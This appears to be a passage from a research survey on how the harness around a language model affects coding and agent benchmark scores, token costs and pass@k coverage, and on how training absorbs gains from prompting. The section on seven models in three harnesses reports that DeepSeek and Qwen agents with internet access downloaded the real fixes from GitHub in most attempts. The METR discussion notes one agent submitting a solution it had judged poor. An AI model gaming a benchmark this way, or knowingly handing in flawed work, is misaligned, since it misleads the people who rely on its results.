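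The speed of the price decline is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold on AIME, a harder test. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median of 73-fold for a broad index of tests, but the average is either 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether one outlying group of models is included.

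Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, uses a more cautious figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. Ord argues that inference costs are a lasting burden because, unlike training costs, they can't be spread across more users. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

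Falling token prices may make a method that is too expensive for users today affordable next year, but they don't change its cost relative to the alternatives. If the price of all computation falls equally, a harness that costs 80 times as much as a plain answer still costs 80 times as much, and the break-even number of answers stays the same.

The reply also fails for a fixed model, because much of the decline comes from new training runs. The fall from 30 cents to 0.04 cents required OpenAI to train a new model. Without new models, prices could still fall through better chips, more efficient software for running models and lower profit margins. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of computation. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that means the price of computation has fallen about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, offsetting a tenfold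 increase in the cost of an answer would take more than five years, unless better software sped up the decline.

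## How much the harness matters for current models

Changing the harness has raised a model's score by more than 30 points in some cases and made no measurable difference in others. In 2026 several groups tested this on recent models, each running the same model on the same tasks in several finished harnesses. Most found small differences in success and large differences in cost, but there are clear exceptions.

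### Why the test needs a rerun

The same model in the same harness rarely gets the same score twice. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs in which the random seed and each test container's resources also affected the score. Two equally good harnesses can therefore score several points apart if each is run only once.

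The remedy is to run one harness twice and use the difference as a yardstick. Liu and Han count flips, meaning tasks that succeed in one run and fail in the other. If two harnesses are equally good, each flip is equally likely to favour either one. With f flips among n tasks, the difference between the two success rates then has a standard deviation of

√f / n.

With 6 flips on 45 tasks, the standard deviation is 5.4 points. Even if all six flips favoured the same harness, a gap of 13 points, the result would be only just significant, because chance alone would produce so one-sided a split 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, of the time. With the same rate of flips on 445 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points, and a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points.

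### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han compared the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent with two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. Both products have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and summarise the history when it grows long. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Hard45 contains the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and pool447 contains the other 447 tasks that would run, of which 445 could be scored. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

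The table shows the share of the hard45 tasks that each model solved, averaged over one to three runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3% | 38.9% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9% | 48.9% | 42.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
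| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Each harness came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models differed by at most about 1.5 points, and chance could explain every difference.

Four of the models also ran on pool447, which is large enough to rule out large differences between harnesses. In eight of the twelve comparisons (three pairs of harnesses on each of four models), the 90% confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded a difference of more than 2 points.

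Changing the harness also flipped about as many individual results as rerunning the same one. On hard45, the median was 13% of tasks for both, compared with 26% for a new model. If a harness were better at particular tasks, it should do better on the same ones in a second run. With the two Qwen models, the same harness did better both times on 5 of the tasks where the harnesses differed, and the better harness switched on 7. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

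A single run can mislead researchers about whether the harness affects scores. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on pool447, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Effects that depend on the model

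Some differences between harnesses were too large to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than those of the other two harnesses. The probable cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When Claude Code hit its limit, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts with a higher limit, but a gain of that size could be due to chance.

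With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on hard45. On pool447 the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points, so the effect depended on the tasks even for one model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with each of four models on a wider range of work, including customer service and long-term planning, and also found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

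Costs varied more than success rates. On hard45, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Much of the cost comes from text that the harness resends at every step. The instructions and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness with a short prompt can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps, because the history grows with every step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs of all three harnesses were within 10% of one another.

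*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found an even greater contrast for two other models, with the choice of harness changing the success rate by at most 8 points but the token cost by a factor of 40.

### Other tests with small differences

In February 2026 METR tested whether its general-purpose harnesses were limiting models' performance. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's simple ReAct harness. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe harness, where copies of the model advise on each step, propose actions and rate them.

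Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the harness METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. On CORE-Bench, the same model had gained 36 points from switching to Claude Code, so the weakness of the earlier harness may account for much of that gain.

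The test was somewhat unfair to Codex and Claude Code, because they are built to work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought prompts telling the agents not to give up early might help moderately.

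Models may also have seen public benchmark tasks in training. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided this by using 80 tasks from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error are about 9 points for Opus and 6 for GPT-5.5, so the study can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction.

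The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, and GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses and showed no such pattern. But if the result holds up, teams that mostly repair existing code should use a different harness from teams that mostly write short programs, even though a test that combined both kinds of work would show no difference.

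The neutral harness was slower. With Opus, it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness, and 11 of those 32 runs had already produced a correct fix. It also appeared to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task, but 58 runs have no record of token use, and accounting for them could move the ratio anywhere between 0.7 and 2.3. An earlier version of the study put the ratio at 2.6 because a software error counted cached tokens twice.

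In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a popular set of software tasks and ran three open-weight models on all 642 that remained.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Dan and colleagues estimate that the harness explains 0.3% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest is variation from run to run. The model's share is small partly because these three models have similar scores. The harness again affected token use for some models and not others. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses.

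*BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software written in a specialised programming language, had a similar result. With five runs on each of 101 tasks, switching between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot made no significant difference to bug fixing, but switching models did. This result is based on only two comparisons between harnesses and two between models.

Newer releases of a harness don't necessarily score higher with the same model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with a fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no significant improvement, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to compare one release reliably with the next, but a strong upward trend across 35 releases would probably have shown. Liu and Han similarly found that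 Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on hard45 when it ran in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier.

All these studies compare one working harness with another. Even mini-SWE-agent gives the model a loop and a shell, which are enough to find a file, change it and run the tests. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the value of having a harness at all. They suggest that once a model can act and see what happened, further features add little on most software repairs.

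### Tests with larger differences

Everyday tasks may be more sensitive to the harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in each of five harnesses on 100 chores, such as choosing a restaurant based on conflicting emails, saved web pages and bookings. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.3 points, compared with a typical gap of 47.9 points between the best and worst models in the same harness.

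That comparison exaggerates the importance of the model, because the 18 models range from flagships to small, cheap ones, while the five harnesses are all finished products. A range also tends to grow with the number of things compared. Among the five strongest models, the typical spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
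|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

Koc and colleagues do not compare these gaps with the variation between reruns, but their repeated attempts allow a rough check. Each score for GPT-6 Astra is based on 900 attempts, made in groups of three under identical conditions, and 26% of the groups contained both a success and a failure. With that much inconsistency, the highest and lowest scores from five equally good harnesses would differ by about 2 points by chance. Most of the observed gaps are larger, so some of the effect is real. Much of it comes from running other companies' models in Claude Code. Without the Claude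 Code column, the median spread for these five models falls from 9.6 points to 3.8.

The scores also depend on strict grading. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but 518 failed only because they didn't name all the files that supported the choice. A harness whose instructions encourage fuller answers could score higher on such a test without making the model better at choosing. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, though it came third of the five on average.

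Changing the effort setting could matter more than changing the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5% at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest, while its scores with the best and worst harnesses were only 4 points apart.

Two benchmarks built to compare harnesses show wider gaps. According to Liu and Han, scores on Harness-Bench spanned 23.8 points across six harnesses running the same set of models, and an early version of Claw-SWE-Bench reported a gap of 27.4 points among five harnesses running one model. Liu and Han caution that almost all published gaps of this kind come from single runs. But these gaps are much larger than the 2 to 6 points that reruns produced on SWE-bench Verified, so chance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

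A harness can also score badly because of how researchers connected it to the test. In the early version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The revised version (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison three times and reported averages of 19.3% and 71.2%. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its fix as a patch, a text that lists every changed line with its exact position. In 69.1% of the tasks, errors in the patch stopped it from being applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software extracted the changes.

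The adapter added about 52 points, more than twice the largest gap between harnesses in the revised version. Every harness in the main comparison had a full adapter, so this result doesn't show that adapters caused the gap. Some adapters may still have fitted the test better than others, and nobody has measured how much that contributed.

The revised version covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs of each combination on 350 tasks. The gap in success rate between the best and worst harness was 24.3 percentage points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.1. Without GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, and a version of it improved by automated search, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points with Qwen, 5.6 with DeepSeek and 4.4 with GLM. GenericAgent was also the cheapest harness with all three models. With DeepSeek, it solved 71.5% of the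 tasks for $12, while Hermes Agent, the most successful, solved 81.7% for $36. Part of the difference in success therefore reflects how much compute each harness uses.

A small context window can also make two harnesses perform differently, as it did in Lewis's test. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks. Most of those attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the overflows had little effect on mini-SWE-agent's score.

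### Whether stronger models gain less

A strong model might need less help from its harness, because it can plan its work and recover from its mistakes. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked for this pattern in data from the software company Ramp. Ramp had run 13 models both in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. GPT-6 Luna, a weak model, scored 9.8 points lower in the generic harness than in its developer's. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model named, scored 0.4 points lower, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher.

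The overall trend just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). A model's general strength explained about 30% of the variation, so other factors evidently matter a lot. For example, Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same overall strength, but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8.

On SWE-bench Verified, a fuller harness added fewer points for a newer model than for an older one, but the results provide no evidence that the relative benefit has shrunk. In Guo and colleagues' figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.4 points higher in a fuller harness than in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but it already solved 93.1% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which left little room for a gain. As a share of the tasks each model failed in mini-SWE-agent, the gain was 22%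 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for Opus 5.5. This comparison is rough because the fuller harnesses differ and the true gap for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.9 points.

The same ceiling affects SWE-Bench Pro V2. The best harness removed a similar share of the worst harness's failures for Inkling (47%) and Kimi K3 (43%), even though their spreads were 7.5 and 1.7 points. GLM-5.3 fits the idea better, at about 20%. In the experiments where strong models built harnesses for weaker ones, the gains also closed a similar share of the gap for both models tested.

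ShellBench is a better test of whether strong models gain less from the harness, because even the best models fail more than a third of its tasks. The harness mattered slightly more for strong models there, with a median spread between harnesses of 9.6 points for the five strongest and 6.2 for the five weakest. On Claw-SWE-Bench, however, the weakest model had the widest gap between harnesses. The evidence suggests that the harness can add only a few points on benchmarks a strong model has nearly solved, but it doesn't show that stronger models generally have less to gain on tasks that are still difficult for them.

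Training also complicates the comparison, because developers may train a model in their own harness, making it both stronger and more familiar with that harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. Commercial models don't show such a strong dependence. Opus 5.5 led by at most about 4 points in Claude Code, and in ShellBench the five OpenAI models averaged 51.6% in OpenAI's own Codex and 53.2% in Pi. However, all five did worst in Claude Code, so a model that does well in a neutral harness may still do badly in one built for a competitor's models.

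## Whether harnesses extend what a model can solve

A harness can improve a model's reliability, so that it succeeds more often on tasks it already solves sometimes. It can also widen the model's coverage to tasks it practically never solved before. Someone who asks each question once may not care which kind of gain raised the score. But reliability can't improve further once the model always solves the tasks it can already solve, so how much harnesses can help depends largely on whether they also widen coverage.

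### What a pass@k curve can and cannot show

Plotting pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, helps show whether a harness solves new tasks or only solves the same ones more reliably. Suppose harness A always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while harness B has a 20% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, A scores 50% and B scores 20%. With four attempts, B scores 59%, and with twenty it solves almost all the tasks, while A still scores 50%. If a new harness scores higher with one attempt but the old one catches up as attempts increase, the gain was mostly in reliability. If the lead persists, the new harness probably solves tasks that the old one doesn't.

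No finite number of attempts proves that a task is out of reach. A model gives every possible token some probability, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any correct answer will turn up eventually. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. What repeated failure can do is limit the success rate. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the standard bound: after n failures and no successes, the chance of success per attempt is, with 95% confidence, at most

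1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is 4.6% after 64 failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.04% after 8,192. So "unsolved in 128 attempts" means the model succeeds less than about once in 43 tries, which may still be often enough to matter to someone with a good verifier and a large budget.

### A small model with a new harness against a large one

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied this test to harness optimization. They used Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads earlier attempts and rewrites the harness, to propose up to 40 harnesses per search. They then ran the original and the chosen harness 64 or 128 times on each test task. For comparison, they ran a stronger system in the original harness.

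In the three text tasks, the model had to name a disease from its symptoms (Symptom2Disease), the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench) or the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). For these tasks, the small model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger one was GPT-OSS-120B. For the Wikipedia questions in HotpotQA, the small model was Qwen3-8B and the stronger one was Qwen3-32B. For AppWorld, where an agent works across several simulated apps, both systems used GPT-OSS-120B, but the stronger one was set to a higher reasoning effort.

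| Tasks | Measure | Original harness | Optimized harness | Stronger system, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | pass@128 | 70.7% | 70.7 to 73.2% | 78.0% |
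| AppWorld, hard tasks | pass@128 | 82.5% | 88.9 to 92.1% | 92.1% |

With the new harness, the small model scored 16 points higher than the large one on LawBench when given a single attempt. The two were tied at about 11 attempts, and the large model led by 4 points at 64. The small model improved mostly by becoming more reliable on cases it could already solve. Of the 53 cases it had solved at least once with the old harness, it still solved 49 with the new one, and these account for 21 of the 25 points it gained at pass@1.

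It also solved seven cases that it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, but no longer solved four that it had solved before. The seven added 4.6 points to pass@1 on the 100-case test, so the model now solved each about two thirds of the time on average. That is too often to be luck, so the gain in coverage is real, though small. On USPTO, by contrast, the success rate on the seven newly solved reactions was only about 3%, and another 64 attempts with the old harness might well have solved some of them. The Symptom2Disease results at 64 attempts are a poor measure of coverage because the test has only 22 possible diagnoses, and 64 random guesses would include the right one 95% of the time.

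The gap between 56% and 60% on LawBench is only four cases, too few to be convincing alone. But Kim and colleagues repeated the whole search three times, and each time the small model's average over the three text tasks fell below the large model's at 64 attempts.

The results on hard tasks also come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with 41 hard HotpotQA questions and 63 hard AppWorld tasks, so the stronger system's lead would be two or three questions on HotpotQA and zero to two tasks on AppWorld. Still, no chosen harness beat the stronger system on hard tasks at any number of attempts, and neither did any of the 40 candidates from one HotpotQA search. When the researchers gave the search more hard questions to learn from, the small model's pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but its pass@128 stayed at 73.2%.

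However, a harness can widen a model's coverage even if the model still loses to a stronger system. On the hard AppWorld tasks, with the same model at the same effort, the new harness raised the number solved at least once from 52 to between 56 and 58, about as much as a higher reasoning effort would. In an exception to the general pattern, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness solved 89.0% of all the HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, more than the 85.3% that GPT-OSS-120B solved in the original harness.

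A harness can even narrow coverage when it is used on a new subject. The researchers ran the harness they had optimized for the text tasks, unchanged, on three other classification tests, and its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below the original harness's. The likely reason, judging from the code, is that the harness uses a prompt allowing several labels per answer whenever a test has many short labels. That prompt suits legal cases with more than one charge, but Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, accepts exactly one label. When asked about getting a new card in the United States, the model gave the correct label and an extra one, and the grader marked the answer wrong. More attempts rarely fix this mistake, because the same instructions encourage it each time.

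### The film producer's page

One HotpotQA question depended on a fact about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Both the original harness and the optimized one could search Wikipedia twice. The original used its second search to restate the question. It never retrieved Litto's page in 128 attempts, and reported that the text did not mention the producer. The optimized harness used its second search to look up the name it had just found. It retrieved the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

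Repeating the old procedure was nearly useless here because every attempt made the same kind of search and got the same kind of result. The model could have read the page but never received it. Changing the search gave the model a fact that was not in its prompt and apparently not in its memory.

A harness has fewer ways to help when the input is fixed. It can reorder the text, add instructions or split the problem into steps, but the facts stay the same. Over many attempts with the old harness, the model may find the same line of reasoning by chance, so the old harness tends to solve the same problems eventually. The seven new LawBench cases are an exception, since the facts of each case were the same under both harnesses. A proof discussed in the next section shows that a harness can, in principle, even compute things that the model inside it cannot.

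*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into its measure, pass@(k, T), which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model normally has to look up the film and then the director. With T = 1, it can't use the first result to write a second search, however large k is, so it would have to guess the director's name or already know it.

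More searching is not enough by itself, though. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the share of such questions that a 7-billion-weight model could solve levelled off after two rounds, the number the questions require. Kim and colleagues raised the limits on their HotpotQA harness from 4 model calls and 2 searches to 12 of each, with more passages per search, but average coverage did not improve (87.8% with the tight limits, 87.2% with the loose ones). George Litto's page is therefore a favourable example, because the harness helped there by searching for the right thing, and that was evidently not the obstacle on most hard HotpotQA questions.

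### The same dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers had already debated this distinction for training. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

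Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k rewards lucky answers. This is particularly a problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. They therefore counted a correct answer only if a second model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

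Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They saw the same crossing on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it found hardest, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Wen and colleagues' stricter count showed no clear advantage for the trained model on three other sets of problems. That count also relies on a judge model with only 8 billion weights, which they ran several times per solution because its verdicts sometimes conflicted.

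Wu and colleagues went through the problems one by one, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. In every comparison, the trained model lost more problems than it gained, though the larger models changed very little. One model with 1.5 billion weights gained 48 and lost 175. The pattern differed between kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | One attempt, base model | One attempt, trained model | Many attempts, base model | Many attempts, trained model |
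|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

On a few other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

The best explanation for these differences comes from an experiment that controlled everything the models had learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, which the models could already solve within 128 attempts. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, provided the training problems were slightly harder than the familiar ones (11 to 14 operations). So whether reinforcement learning widens coverage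 depends on both the training problems and the test problems. The models had only 100 million weights, and nobody can identify so precisely which problems a commercial model has already seen.

Training might widen coverage more easily for tool use, for the reason the film question suggests. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the number of two-step questions their model could solve in 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100, even though the model did slightly worse with one attempt. But the model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. It also gained five and lost one on questions whose two searches didn't depend on each other, so the result is weak evidence that training widens coverage more when one search depends on the other.

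### Rewriting the harness or trying again

Searching for a better harness involves running the model on the same tasks many times, so some of the apparent gain may come from the extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness search with simple retries, giving each five attempts per task on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark. The table shows averages across three models.

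| Method | No tests available | Solved within five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness for all tasks, rewritten each round | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness for each task, rewritten each round | 71.8% | 85.6% |

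Without tests, the model had to judge its own work, and rewriting the shared harness gave slightly worse results than doing nothing. With tests, every method solved many more tasks, and revising the solution worked best. Rewriting a separate harness for each task worked almost as well, but rewriting the shared harness did worse than making five independent attempts. Wang and colleagues then searched for harnesses using 45 tasks, chose one using another 10, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search.

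This is a fair warning about results that have no retry baseline, but it doesn't show that harness search fails in general. Five rounds with one run per task is a short search, and a gain of a few points could go undetected on 34 test tasks. AutoSaddler searched for longer and gained 10 points on a separate set of tasks, taken from the previous version of the same benchmark. Search can also make a harness worse. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two established methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, finished with a lower score than the starting harness in half of 24 comparisons, by about ten points at worst.

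The result reversed on games. In the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with a person. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions and a strong starting harness. Some agents could also rewrite their memory, instructions and tools as they played. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Letting the agents rewrite only their memory produced about half of Claude's gain and about a quarter of GPT's. The rest came when they could also change their instructions and tools, and they wrote new tools such as one that compares two frames of the game. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

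Scores for single games varied widely between setups, so the averages are more reliable than any one game's score. The scores also depend on how quickly a game is finished, so they don't measure coverage alone. But the contrast with Terminal-Bench makes sense. A shell already lets a model see nearly everything it needs for a command-line task. In an unfamiliar game, the rules are hidden until the agent acts, and a tool that shows what an action changed gives the model information it would otherwise miss.

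### Graders and budgets

The choice of grader can change which model scores higher. The usual grader for HotpotQA requires the exact reference answer, so it rejects "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the reference is "Marcy Playground". Under this grader, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B with one attempt. When Kim and colleagues switched to a grader that accepts a correct answer inside a longer sentence, the larger model scored higher. A harness optimized for the exact-match grader could therefore seem to make a small model better than a large one just by getting it to answer briefly. The shortfall on hard tasks remained when they also used the more lenient graders for the search, so it doesn't depend on exact-match grading.

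The better choice of model depends just as much on the number of attempts. A law firm that asks about each case once, with no way to check the answer, would do better with the small model and its new harness. A developer who can check answers and wants to train the next model on correct solutions to as many cases as possible would do better with the large model after about 11 attempts per case. That figure assumes that an attempt costs the same with either model. If the small model is cheaper to run, it can make more attempts for the same money, so the large model needs a bigger budget to overtake it.

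These experiments may also understate how much a harness can widen coverage, because Kim and colleagues chose harnesses by average score, as most methods do, rather than coverage. Among the 40 candidates from one HotpotQA search, the harness with the best pass@1 did not have the best pass@128. The researchers suggest rewarding a harness for solving hard tasks that earlier ones missed, and keeping several harnesses that succeed on different tasks.

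## How training absorbs what prompting and harnesses discover

A developer who finds a better prompt or harness can use it to produce training data for the next model. If the training works, the new model can get the same results without that prompt or harness. Training has captured almost all of the gain from prompting models to reason step by step, but only part of the gain from long searches and some tools.

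### From a prompt to a trained behaviour

The process usually has four steps:

1. Someone finds a prompt or harness that produces better outputs, such as a request to reason step by step.
2. The developer runs a model this way on many problems whose answers software can check.
3. Training makes the successful outputs more likely, through supervised fine-tuning on saved successes or reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.
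4. The new model works this way when a user simply asks the question.

Chain-of-thought prompting, the first step toward reasoning models, appeared in 2022. OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish its training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. For an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek prompted a base model to write its reasoning before its answer and trained it mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without human-written examples of reasoning. The prompt set the format, and training made the reasoning more useful.

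Zhang and colleagues studied what reinforcement learning adds to a small Qwen model. Sixteen answers to the same competition problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards. The average answer doubled in length, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Use of the word "Wait", which often introduces a check, rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer.

Tool use followed a similar path, and the fine-tuned version of ReAct was an early example. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports that the main public collections of coding-agent records now come from a single harness, OpenHands. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B, running in OpenHands, fixes 29.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Lego, a version fine-tuned on such records, fixes 52.6%.

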